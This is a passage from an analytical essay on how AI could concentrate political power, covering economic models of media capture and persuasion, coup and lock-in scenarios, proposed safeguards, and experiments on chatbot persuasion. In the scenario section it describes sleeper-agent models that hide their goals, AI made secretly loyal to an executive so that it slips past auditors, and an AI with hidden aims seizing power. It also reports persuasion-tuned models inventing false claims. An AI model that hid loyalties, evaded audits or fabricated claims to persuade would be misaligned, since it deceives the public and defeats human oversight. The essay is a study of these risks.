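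In one extension of their model, Besley and Prat let new outlets enter the market at a fixed cost. A higher cost means fewer outlets, which makes capture easier. This suggests that the AI industry may be vulnerable, because few firms can afford to train a leading model. In another extension, outlets choose how much to spend on investigation, and the government pays off only those that have found something. Chatbots that only repeat newspaper reports therefore add little protection, because they have nothing to repeat once the government silences the newspapers.

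A lack of scandals is weak evidence of whether the media are independent or captured. In the version of Besley and Prat's model where politicians choose how much to steal, scandals are rare where the media are very independent, because politicians steal little, and also where the media are captured, because theft goes unreported.

Some cross-country data fit the model. Among 88 countries, chief executives had been in office for 5.3 years on average where newspaper ownership was dispersed, and for 10.8 years where the top five newspapers had more than 75% of the market. State ownership of newspapers was associated with a similar gap. Besley and Prat don't claim that these correlations show cause and effect, and long-serving leaders may well have caused the concentration themselves.

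An autocratic state doesn't have to pay firms to be silent if it can order them to be. In that case τ is close to zero, and n × τ × V stays small however many firms there are. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, Prat accepts that even the strictest ownership limits can't stop a sufficiently powerful autocrat from capturing the media. So having many AI suppliers mainly protects people whose government has to bargain with firms. Under an autocracy, it matters more whether people can use a supplier that the state can't silence.

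The models differ on how much one honest outlet would help. In Besley and Prat's main model, it informs everybody. By Prat's index, an honest outlet with 1% of voters' attention changes almost nothing. Each assumption is reasonable for a different kind of information. Proof that a minister took bribes may spread from a tiny outlet to the whole country, but a correction of the slant in a chatbot's answers about port policy probably won't spread that far.

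### Keeping the public evenly divided

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a ruling group, the elite, that can pay to change public opinion directly. Let p be the share of the public that supports policy 1 over policy 0. Circumstances determine which policy the elite wants in each period, and it doesn't know which it will want later. Under majority rule, it needs the support of at least half the public to get its policy, which is worth H to it. Moving opinion by an amount x costs c(x), which is convex, so each further percentage point costs more than the one before.

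In the last period, the elite has no future to plan for, so it moves opinion just enough for support to reach one half, or not at all if that would cost more than H. Its reach, Δ, is the furthest it is willing to move opinion, where c(Δ) = H.

Suppose that moving a share x of the public costs c(x) = kx² and that the policy is worth H = 1 to the elite. The elite's reach Δ then satisfies kΔ² = 1, so Δ = 1/√k. If k = 25, the reach is 0.2, and the elite can get its way as long as at least 30% of the public already agrees with it. If better AI lowers k to 4, the reach rises to 0.5, and the elite can win even if nobody agrees with it at first, because moving half the public would cost 4 × 0.5² = 1, exactly what the policy is worth.

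Before the last period, the elite also has to consider that it may change its mind. Suppose that k = 25, that 60% of the public supports policy 1, and that the elite wants policy 1 today but is equally likely to want either policy tomorrow. If it leaves opinion alone, it gets policy 1 today. But if it wants policy 0 tomorrow, it will have to move opinion by 10 points, at a cost of 25 × 0.1² = 0.25. The expected cost is half of that, 0.125.

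The elite can instead lower support for policy 1 by 3.3 points now, at a cost of about 0.028. Policy 1 still passes, and a switch tomorrow would cost only 0.111, or 0.056 in expectation. If tomorrow's costs count the same as today's, the expected total is about 0.083, compared with 0.125 if the elite waits. The elite therefore does best to campaign mildly against a policy it currently wants.

Kunievsky proves that the same logic holds when there is no last period. A single elite never moves opinion further from an even split, and it keeps opinion there once the split is even. An evenly divided public insures the elite, which can then have either policy at no further cost. When persuasion is cheaper, the elite moves opinion towards an even split faster.

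Kunievsky calls this polarization, but the term here means only that people are evenly divided, not that they hold extreme views or dislike each other. Such a society might look like a healthy democracy with close votes even though one group gets whatever it wants, so close votes are weak evidence that power is widely shared.

The result depends on the elite's aims changing, because a ruler who always wants the same policy has nothing to insure against. It also depends on the elite needing majority support, so it fits a dominant party, or an autocrat who relies on public approval, better than an autocrat who rules by force.

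Kunievsky then adds a second elite. The two elites take turns in power, always want opposite policies, and have the same cost of persuasion. An even split is now risky, because the rival can use it too. Each elite may therefore prefer to push opinion just beyond the other's reach, to ½ − Δ or ½ + Δ, which Kunievsky calls "semi-lock" positions. With k = 25, these are 30% and 70%.

Suppose elite A is in power and wants policy 1, which 65% of the public supports, and elite B will govern in the next and last period. If A does nothing, B will get whichever policy it wants, because support is only 15 points above 50%, within B's reach of 20. But A can spend 25 × 0.05² = 0.0625 to raise support to 70%, which keeps policy 1 in place under B. If A is equally likely to want either policy in the next period, this is worth 0.5 to A, or 0.45 if A values that period 10% less than the present, and both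 values are well above the 0.0625 spent.

With k = 4, B can shift support by up to 50 points, so the policy is safe only if support is unanimous. Raising support from 65% to 100% would cost A 4 × 0.35² = 0.49, more than the 0.45 A would gain. A therefore doesn't try to change opinion, and B overturns the policy if it wants to.

Kunievsky's numerical solutions for a long series of periods show the same pattern. Broad agreement can last when persuasion is expensive, because neither elite finds it worthwhile to overturn it, but opinion drifts back to an even split when persuasion is cheap. In this model, having two rivals with equally good AI doesn't return power to the public. The rival in office makes the decisions until the other takes over.

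### Rivals who answer each other

In Kunievsky's model, only the party in power persuades anyone. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, study several persuaders who address the same audience. Each persuader chooses what information to produce, for instance which study to commission, but can't lie about the results. The audience knows how each study works and draws the right conclusions from it.

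Suppose voters think there is a 20% chance that a proposed port will pay for itself, and will approve it if the chance is at least 50%. The port company commissions a lenient study, which always comes out favourable if the port would pay for itself, and comes out favourable a quarter of the time if it wouldn't. The chance of a favourable result is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, and half of the favourable results are correct. Voters know how lenient the study is, but a favourable result still raises their estimate to 50%, so they approve. The company gets its port 40% of the time, although the port would pay for itself only 20% of the time.

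If opponents of the port respond to any favourable result with a strict audit, the audit exposes the half of those results that are wrong. The company then wins only 20% of the time, and voters no longer make mistakes. The opponents inform voters only as a way to stop the port.

Competition helps because a persuader can add information but can't remove what others have revealed. If any persuader would gain from the audience knowing more, it will supply the missing information if it can. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition is that, whatever the others reveal, each persuader can on its own bring about any outcome in which the audience knows more. When this condition holds, competition leaves the audience at least as well informed as collusion would, regardless of what the persuaders want. Otherwise, competition can leave the audience better or worse informed.

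Competition can leave the public worse informed. Suppose that Northlight has an encrypted copy of the port's accounts and a rival supplier has the key. Both companies would benefit if the public could read the accounts. But the copy and the key are useless apart, so if each company expects the other to keep quiet, neither has a reason to publish. A single company that owned both would publish the accounts at once.

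Even when the condition holds, a guarantee that the audience will be at least as well informed as under collusion may be weak. Rivals with a common interest in hiding something will hide it without having to agree to do so. Two AI suppliers might compete for customers and still both prefer that voters hear little about the case for regulating AI companies. Voters would then learn no more about that case from two suppliers than from one, unless someone with the opposite interest could also reach them.

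The number of rivals needed for full disclosure also depends on what they want. Two were enough for the port because they wanted opposite things. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), each persuader promotes its own proposal to the same person. Each reveals more as the number of persuaders grows, but they reveal everything only in the limit of infinitely many persuaders.

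In *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (2021), laboratory participants behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Two persuaders revealed more information than a single persuader did, and the people they were trying to persuade earned more as a result, but the persuaders still withheld some information.

### Unequal skill, scarce attention and AI agents

Kunievsky gives both elites the same cost of persuasion, but one might have much better AI. Suppose the cost parameter k is 4 for elite A and 25 for elite B. A is then safe from B with 70% support, whereas B is safe from A only if everyone supports it. A can therefore overturn almost anything B does, so taking turns in office no longer amounts to sharing power.

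Persuasive skill can affect Prat's index only by changing the share of voters who are naive. If a more persuasive assistant raised that share from 10% to 50%, Belmar's power would rise from about 0.02 to 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. To gain as much from attention alone, Belmar would have to become every voter's only source of news. Better persuasion might therefore be the easier way for a supplier that already has a large audience to gain power. Gentzkow and Kamenica leave out persuasive skill, since the audience in their model always draws the right conclusion from the information it has.

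These models also assume that the audience takes in everything it receives, so the strict audit of the port is always noticed. *The Political Economy of Attention* (2024) quotes the economist Herbert Simon's remark that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and raises the concern that people miss politically important facts when they receive too much information. AI makes large volumes of text cheap to produce, and the port company could respond to one strict audit with a hundred lenient ones. If voters chose what to read at random, a controller whose AI wrote 90% of the available text would have a 90% attention share, far above the 50% at which Prat's index reaches its maximum.

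None of the four models includes AI agents that act for citizens, such as the trustworthy news filters that Barnes described. Faithful agents would mean fewer voters who are naive in Prat's sense, and would make Gentzkow and Kamenica's assumption of an attentive audience more realistic.

But agents could also concentrate attention. If half of all voters got their news only through one company's agent, that agent would have an attention share of at least one half, however many newspapers it drew on. Capture would also become cheaper. If a hundred independent newspapers reached voters only through two companies' agents, a government that wanted to suppress a story would have to pay off two companies instead of a hundred newspapers.

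## Scenario studies: the forms that concentrated power could take

Scenario studies describe how somebody might use AI to take over a country. They involve hypothetical systems that nobody has built yet, and they cover many means of gaining power besides persuasion. Davidson and colleagues, for example, consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at persuasion, strategy, hacking and weapons development, and that can control robots in place of soldiers. They assume these abilities, so their work is not evidence that AI will have them.

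Scenarios help show what a route to power requires. If a scenario works only when one company is far ahead of the rest, others can watch the gap between companies and try to keep it small. Scenarios are a much worse guide to probability, because extra detail makes them easier to imagine but less likely to come true. If a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening once the previous ones have, the chance of the whole scenario is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. But there may be dozens of other routes to the same outcome, so an unlikely scenario can still illustrate a serious risk.

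*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* requires separate evidence for each step in a scenario. For example, researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. This supports the claim that an AI could be secretly loyal to someone, but it doesn't show that such an AI would pass an army's tests.

The sociologist Michael Mann divides power into ideological, economic, military and political power. Persuasion is a form of ideological power, which doesn't easily turn into the other three. A film star with a hundred million admirers, for example, can't raise taxes. AI could concentrate all four at once. The same company might run the chatbots people confide in, earn the money that used to go to workers, and supply the army. If such a company ended up in charge, observers could easily attribute to persuasion what it had achieved through money or force.

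### A coup by a small group

Anyone staging a coup today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could reduce or remove this need.

A leader could have an AI workforce that is openly loyal to him. Human soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders, and civil servants can stall or talk to a journalist. AI systems trained to put the leader's instructions first would do none of these things. A head of state could ask for such systems without admitting to any plot, since he is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and in a war scare people might be too rushed to object.

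The loyalty could also be secret. If the chief executive of an AI company had replaced his researchers with obedient AI systems, he could order them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models could do the same to the generation after, and eventually some of them could control an army's drones. Auditors might miss the loyalty, particularly if the company's AI were much better than theirs.

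Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI abilities, including persuasion, strategy, hacking and weapons development. Davidson and colleagues expect AI companies to withhold their most powerful systems from the public, and perhaps from most employees, while chief executives and heads of state demand full access for themselves.

They sketch five coups from beginning to end, and in three of them persuasion hardly matters. In one, the head of a government AI project surrounds the White House with robots secretly loyal to him. In another, a president hacks his own military's robots and imposes martial law. In the third, a chief executive whose company the government wants to break up has his factories build an army of tiny drones.

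In the fourth, a group of officers turns against the civilian government. Most of the military relies on the same AI system for strategic advice. The plotters hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded.

This is a version of Linch's example, in which each general believes that the others support a coup. Mature democracies rarely have coups, partly because soldiers expect other soldiers to stay loyal. Elsewhere, a few battalions have sometimes been enough to take power, because the rest of the army believed the coup had already succeeded and didn't intervene. The plan requires that most officers trust one adviser and that the plotters can alter what it tells them, but it doesn't require superhuman skill at argument.

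The new ruler might be a company's chief executive, a head of state or a group of officers, so this form fits firms as well as states. He could later replace even his closest allies with AI and would then no longer have to keep them happy. (If the AI had hidden aims of its own, it might take power from him in turn.)

### An elected leader who removes the checks

Persuasion plays its largest role in the fifth story. A head of state cites national security to bring all advanced AI development under a new government agency, and only he can use the AI's full abilities. His party wins landslides with expertly targeted messages. He uses AI to watch the population and to take selected opponents to court. Then he secretly attacks the country's own infrastructure, blames a foreign power and claims emergency powers. By the end, he has so much influence over public opinion and faces so few checks that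 he can dissolve the legislature without serious opposition.

Persuasion wins the leader his elections and keeps people from objecting at the end. The steps in between rely mostly on government powers, so this form fits a state that is turning from a democracy into an autocracy. AI labour would help with those steps. Many governments lack the staff to use all their legal powers. A leader with cheap AI officials could enforce every minor rule against his opponents. He could also replace officials who might refuse an order, including those who run elections, with AI.

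A landslide can remove a check that an ordinary victory leaves in place. Suppose two-thirds of a 100-seat parliament can change the constitution. The governing party holds 52 seats, and in 16 other districts it trails its only rival by less than 4 percentage points. If AI persuasion moves 2% of the voters in those districts from the rival to the governing party, the gap changes by 4 points and the party wins all 16. With 68 seats, it can change the constitution without anyone else's agreement, so here a small gain in votes does concentrate power.

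The story has a weak point near its beginning, though. The leader gets his superhuman persuader by taking sole control of the country's AI, so he has to win that control without it. Until then, the companies, the legislature and the opposition may have equally good AI and can use it to argue against the plan.

### A few owners rule while elections continue

Rose Hadshar, who wrote about coups with Davidson, thinks power could also become concentrated without anything resembling a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she imagines a future United States where nobody has a job but elections still take place. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems that favour the technology companies that run those systems. The candidates compete to offer the public the most generous benefits. People are getting richer and go along with it, while a handful of owners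 decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone reads and believes.

People in this scenario keep the right to vote, but their votes no longer affect the most important decisions. The owners may belong to several competing companies. In that case, control would be private but without a single controller.

Much of the concentration comes from money. Hadshar expects AI eventually to make human labour worthless, so people would gain nothing by striking, and governments would get their revenue from AI instead of taxes on wages. Countries that depend on oil revenue give some idea of what might follow. By her rough figures, oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea, and only Norway is a healthy democracy. Norway may have escaped the usual problems because it had strong democratic institutions before the oil money arrived,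 or because it depends less on oil. The second explanation is more worrying, since Hadshar thinks nearly all state revenue could one day come from AI.

Almost all voters would lose by this, but she argues that they may let it happen because they don't understand what is going on and so can't organise to keep their power. Events may move too fast for them, the powerful may have much better AI for making sense of the world than everyone else has, or the powerful may deliberately confuse and distract the public. Only the last possibility involves persuasion, so the public could end up just as ignorant without anyone trying to mislead it.

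Even deliberate interference may not take much skill. An owner could avoid new limits without convincing voters that oligarchy is good, as long as they vote on other issues. Hadshar expects there to be many, such as war, unemployment and whether AI systems deserve rights. Rich and influential people might also fail to resist, because a lasting loss of power could look much like ordinary corruption from outside. The owners could also buy some of them off instead of persuading them.

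Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objects that the public doesn't trust AI much. Few people would expect ChatGPT to be impartial about OpenAI, for instance. Hadshar replies that people also had reason to distrust the internet, yet learned which parts to believe. She adds that they may need AI to keep up with the news. She accepts that very obvious bias might drive them away. The greater danger is bias mild enough for people to keep using the system.

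She also suggests worrying less about the general public and more about how journalists and supreme courts will get their information. Journalists and judges check the powerful more directly than most voters do, and whoever controls the AI would have far fewer people to mislead.

### A company that advises the government

A company could also gain power over a government by advising it. The 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration illustrates this with an invented company called Apex AI. Besley and Prat's model describes the reverse form of capture, in which the government controls the media.

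In 2029, Apex builds an AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The US government fears that China will overtake it and puts all American AI development under a secret council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and also provides the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue.

The president then proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and its rival Paradox 60% of the country's AI computing power. The council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology, predict economic collapse if he blocks it. Citizens ask their personal AI advisers about the merger. Most of these advisers are weaker versions of Apex's or Paradox's own models, and they argue persuasively that the merger is in the national interest. The president's proposal fails.

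Apex holds only a third of the seats, so it depends on what the other six members read and hear. It is persuading people who have asked for advice and have nothing equally good to check it against. This requires trust more than eloquence, and the trust of the council and its staff may matter more to Apex than the trust of a million citizens.

Both companies' models support the merger because both companies gain from it. As in Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, rivals with a common interest will hide the same facts. If Paradox had stood to lose, its models might have exposed the slant in Apex's. The scenario also depends on the bias going undetected, which happens because outsiders have only less advanced models. An independent supplier with equally good AI would make this much less likely.

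### Lock-in

Any of these arrangements might collapse after a few years, or it might lead to lock-in, where an arrangement of power or values becomes very hard to reverse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a survey of the problems that very fast AI progress could bring, lists several technologies that might cause lock-in. A regime could use surveillance and accurate lie detection to find dissenters before they organise. AI soldiers and officials could stay loyal permanently, whereas human supporters waver. Constitutions and scriptures help institutions survive for centuries because people can copy them unchanged, and AI might let people copy a whole regime in the same way.

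AI could also make promises binding. Two states might program their automated armies to enforce a treaty indefinitely. Hadshar worries that several rulers could use such a treaty to divide the world's resources among themselves permanently, so lock-in doesn't require a single winner.

Dictatorships have ended because the dictator died, his supporters deserted him or a rival state was stronger. Hadshar points out that other powers conquered Nazi Germany and, less directly, outcompeted the Soviet Union. A single world power would have no rivals, and an AI government could keep pursuing a dictator's aims after his death.

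Lock-in could benefit whoever is in power when it happens, but it best fits an autocratic state, which already has police and surveillance. Persuasion adds little once a ruler can rely on force. It may matter more for locking in values than for keeping a ruler in power. If AI tutors and companions taught the same beliefs to every generation, as in Barnes's pessimistic scenario, those beliefs might outlast the government that chose them.

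It is hard to show that any arrangement would be permanent. Hadshar is sceptical of claims about "forever", although she thinks that even ten years of extremely concentrated power would be worth preventing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines people's loss of influence as an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent and there is no realistic way to restore it. A country that lets AI make most of its decisions has not suffered such a catastrophe as long as its people can still overrule or replace the AI.

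Concentrated power isn't automatically a catastrophe in the everyday sense either. 80,000 Hours mentions some possible benefits. A sole AI developer wouldn't have to neglect safety to beat its competitors, though the race to become the sole developer could make everyone more reckless. A completely secure ruler would have less reason to torture dissidents, but also less reason to care about anyone else. Unchecked rule can go very badly, as it did when the Khmer Rouge killed a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, but this example doesn't show how often that happens.

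### Force as a substitute for consent

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how automated armies and bureaucracies could mean that rulers no longer need other people's cooperation. A ruler with enough robots that obey him wouldn't have to persuade anybody, so a persuasive AI might add nothing to his power.

This is a good argument about a fully automated state, but a partly automated state is different. Suppose a president can seize power illegally if 60 of the army's 100 units support him. The table shows how many human-led units he has to win over as machines replace the others. The machines obey him in the middle column and refuse illegal orders in the right-hand column.

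| Automated units | Human-led units needed if machines obey him | Human-led units needed if machines refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| 30 | 30 of 70 (43%) | 60 of 70 (86%) |
| 50 | 10 of 50 (20%) | impossible |
| 60 | none | impossible |

Suppose a leader who needs military support has an AI that could win over a fifth of the human commanders. The AI would be no use to him at the start of automation, but it would be decisive once half the units were automated and obeyed him. Soon afterwards, he would no longer need it. Automation therefore first makes persuasion more valuable, because he has fewer people to persuade, and later makes it unnecessary. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that commanders decide separately, whereas real commanders would watch each other.

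Persuasion may matter even earlier, when a country decides whom its AI systems should obey. In one example from Davidson and colleagues, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI systems that put his directives first. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts allow it. To get this far, he has to win over, or at least not provoke, a fairly small number of judges, legislators and generals.

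80,000 Hours imagines AI campaigns tailored to each member of Congress that combine arguments with offers of money and help with re-election. A controller could run such a campaign without owning a popular chatbot. Experiments on ordinary voters may be a poor guide to how well it would work, because politicians have expert advisers and are used to people wanting things from them.

The importance of persuasion also depends on how fast AI develops. Hadshar thinks that interference with public understanding may matter more in a slow transition, because such interference takes time to produce power. In a very fast transition, someone might have a robot army before a propaganda campaign had achieved much.

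80,000 Hours considers the possibility that someone with vastly superior AI could persuade others to hand over power, without force or money, but finds this even more like science fiction than an automated military coup. It also thinks that interfering with people's understanding probably wouldn't lead to extreme concentration of power on its own.

Davidson and colleagues don't know how large AI's advantage in persuasion and strategy will be. They expect extra workers to help less in these areas than in technological research. A million AI engineers could probably design a great many weapons, but a million AI speechwriters might not produce a much better speech than ten would. The number of AI workers is therefore a weaker reason to expect superhuman persuasion than superhuman engineering.

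### Proposed safeguards

Many of the proposed safeguards deal with force. Davidson and colleagues want armies to buy AI from several independent suppliers and to ensure that no one person commands enough automated weapons for a coup. Like Cotra, they also want developers to train AI to follow the law. If AI does follow the law, automation makes an illegal seizure of power harder, as the right-hand column of the table illustrates.

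Law-following AI would be less effective against a leader who gains power by lawful persuasion. Campaigning and lobbying are legal, and a request for help with a speech looks the same whether or not the speaker plans to cancel the next election. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that companies log how people use their models and look for suspicious patterns across many sessions.

They also propose that government AI shouldn't serve partisan interests, that no model should have instructions to influence people without their knowledge, and that everyone should be able to read the rules for any model they talk to. Of all the proposals, these rules deal most directly with persuasion. But suppliers would have to write and publish the rules and make their models follow them, and outsiders would need some way to check that the models do.

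Someone also has to decide what the rules mean in disputed cases. If the AI follows the intentions of the people who wrote them, those people gain a great deal of power. If it defers to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If it relies on its own reading of the text, someone may find a loophole. Davidson and colleagues suggest testing models on as many strange cases as possible beforehand, although they accept that this won't find every problem.

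For persuasion and strategy, the main recommendation is that developers release these abilities to the public where possible, and otherwise give legislators from several parties, auditors and journalists the same access as the head of state. This would weaken the premise that only a few parties control the best AI. An important exception to the recommendation is extremely powerful persuasion, which might be destabilising if everyone had it. Sharing a model also doesn't make its users equal, because a government can afford to run far more copies than a newspaper can.

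Some safeguards may only change who is most likely to seize power. Hadshar gives the example of audits that search models for secret loyalties, which would make it harder for a company to stage a coup. But a well-meaning company might want a hidden way to disable its models if a government used them to seize power, and an audit would expose that too. Government oversight of AI companies likewise restrains the companies and strengthens the government. AI tools that help citizens organise could also help plotters.

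Hadshar would prioritize measures that help against several dangers at once, such as better AI for courts, legislatures and investigative journalists. Inside companies, independent boards and voting rules could restrain a chief executive.

Davidson and colleagues admit that a determined leader might remove safeguards on the way to power, but they think safeguards would still help. A government can't change the terms of a supplier's contract by itself, and many leaders might try to seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. 80,000 Hours warns that publicising the danger could give ambitious people ideas, or start a scramble in which each side grabs power because it expects the others to.

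## Survey experiments: how far AI shifts political opinions

Most of the evidence on how well AI persuades comes from survey experiments in which paid participants state an opinion, chat with an AI instructed to change it, and state their opinion again. A 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, which Hackenburg and colleagues cite, found AI no more persuasive than people on average, but newer models are much more persuasive.

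### Voters in three countries

Before national elections, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of two candidates. In the American experiment, participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot instructed to stay respectful and factual (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). They rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

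| Election | Candidates | Participants | Shift among a candidate's opponents | Changed voting intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris, Trump | 2,306 | almost 4 points (Trump supporters towards Harris) | about 1 in 25 |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney, Poilievre | about 1,500 | up to 10 points | about 1 in 10 |
| Poland, 2025 | Trzaskowski, Nawrocki | about 2,100 | up to 10 points | about 1 in 10 |

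The candidates and the American sample size come from Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and the other sample sizes come from Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. The shifts among opponents come from Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). The last column is an estimate by David Rand, a senior author of the study, reported in News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

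The largest shift, 10 points or more, was among about 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. People who knew less about politics were also easier to persuade. Prior knowledge may therefore explain much of the difference between countries, since Americans had been hearing about Donald Trump for years. If so, persuasive AI could matter more in referendums and local elections than in a presidential race.

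All these studies measured effects on people who had agreed to talk to an AI. Participants knew that it would try to persuade them, which may have made them more guarded than someone who asks an assistant a casual question, but they also gave it their attention. In the larger set of British experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes on average. So people don't seem to mind such conversations once they have started. This is little evidence of how many voters would start one outside a paid survey.

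The American participants also didn't hear from both chatbots. In a real campaign, a voter whom one side's AI has moved by 4 points may meet the other side's AI the next day. The participants also stated a preference rather than casting a vote. The setting can matter a lot too. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment, reports little effect from stealth persuasion, but a single open conversation about the same issue moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or about a third of the typical spread of opinion.

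### Against advertisements, debaters and canvassers

Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with campaign videos, measuring the share of people who supported a policy at all. A video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support for letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state university fees by 13.5 percentage points, while chatbots raised it by 20.3. Chatbots increased opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video from an earlier experiment.

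These numbers look much bigger than those for American voters, partly because anyone who moves from neutral to mild support counts as a full convert. People also spent more time with the chatbots than with the videos, so some of the chatbots' advantage may come from attention rather than skill.

Persuasiveness also varied by model. In the second of two experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people on average, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. The four suppliers could have restricted what their models would argue for on these two issues, but across both experiments a model refused to argue for its assigned side in only one conversation.

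Human experts are a harder test than advertisements. In four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade, Hackenburg and colleagues had AI compete with several kinds of human persuader in text chats. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was human. The effects below are measured against a chat with an AI about a non-political topic.

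| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament began with 1,154 people, and only about the top tenth went on to face the AI. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policy questions, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They were later coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them, reading its instructions and seeing what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They made more factual claims after the coaching, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

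AI's average effect in the first two experiments was 13.9 points. The most persuasive of the 275 humans, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points. AI also won over 48% of the people who initially disagreed with it, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders.

This is good evidence of superhuman persuasion in typed conversations about policy between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that experienced politicians, negotiators or salespeople might do better than the people they tested, and that AI might not outperform persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts.

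The fourth experiment measured behaviour instead of opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. So AI's advantage extends beyond survey answers, although giving away part of an unexpected pound is a much smaller decision than choosing a government.

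### More claims, true or false

AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to about the debaters' message length and speed. The estimated difference in persuasiveness was then zero, give or take 1.7 points. The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI without the limits wrote 294 words in less than a second. With the limits, the AI also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37.

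The groups of humans and AI systems that made more claims persuaded more people. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in their effects, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants also thought the slowed AI made weaker arguments and taught them less. Their ratings of its warmth fell too, but only by about half as much.

Slowing the AI changed both the number of claims and the waiting time, so this comparison can't fully separate their effects. But it suggests that AI's lead depends on the medium. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, and people speak several times faster. Listeners also can't take in speech as fast as an AI produces text. Human experts might therefore compete better in person or on the phone.

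The 2025 British experiments provide more direct evidence, because Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned instructions to the models. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values worked less well. On average, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

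However, the extra claims were often false. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that fact-checking rated as accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In Scientific American, Rand attributes the drop to the model running out of good evidence and starting to make things up.

Falsehoods don't seem to persuade better than facts. In one test, researchers told a model to use invented information, and it was no more persuasive. This is weak evidence because the instruction raised the model's share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Falsehoods don't seem to persuade worse either, which gives the controller a lot of discretion.

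Suppose Belmar's assistant has 12 true facts in favour of the port and invents 8 more claims. If each claim does add 0.3 points, the invented ones add 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 points. This gives a controller with a weak case a clear incentive to invent claims, though one with a strong case has little need to. The audience is unlikely to object, because in the contests with human experts, whether people felt their partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

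Chatbots can also be inaccurate without anyone intending it. Lin and colleagues told their chatbots to stick to the facts, but those that supported right-leaning candidates made more false claims in all three countries. A controller that wants accurate chatbots therefore has to do more than instruct them to be factual.

Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that the link between the number of claims and persuasion may not always hold. The same instruction to provide information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points. Conversations with more named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, but those in which the AI suggested actions, such as signing a petition, were more persuasive. Part of that difference may arise because an AI is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who is already changing their mind. Chen and colleagues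 rated how prominent the evidence was instead of counting claims, so their findings and the earlier result on claims can both be right. The number of claims explains fairly well why AI is more persuasive than humans, but it may not explain why some models are more persuasive than others.

### Who can build a strong persuader

If a model's persuasiveness depended mainly on its size, the few firms that can afford the largest models would have the most persuasive ones. To test whether it does, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 19 models in conversations with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The table shows how much each change added to persuasiveness.

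| Change | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power for training | 1.6 |
| A hundred times more computing power for training | 3.2 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
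| Personalisation | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

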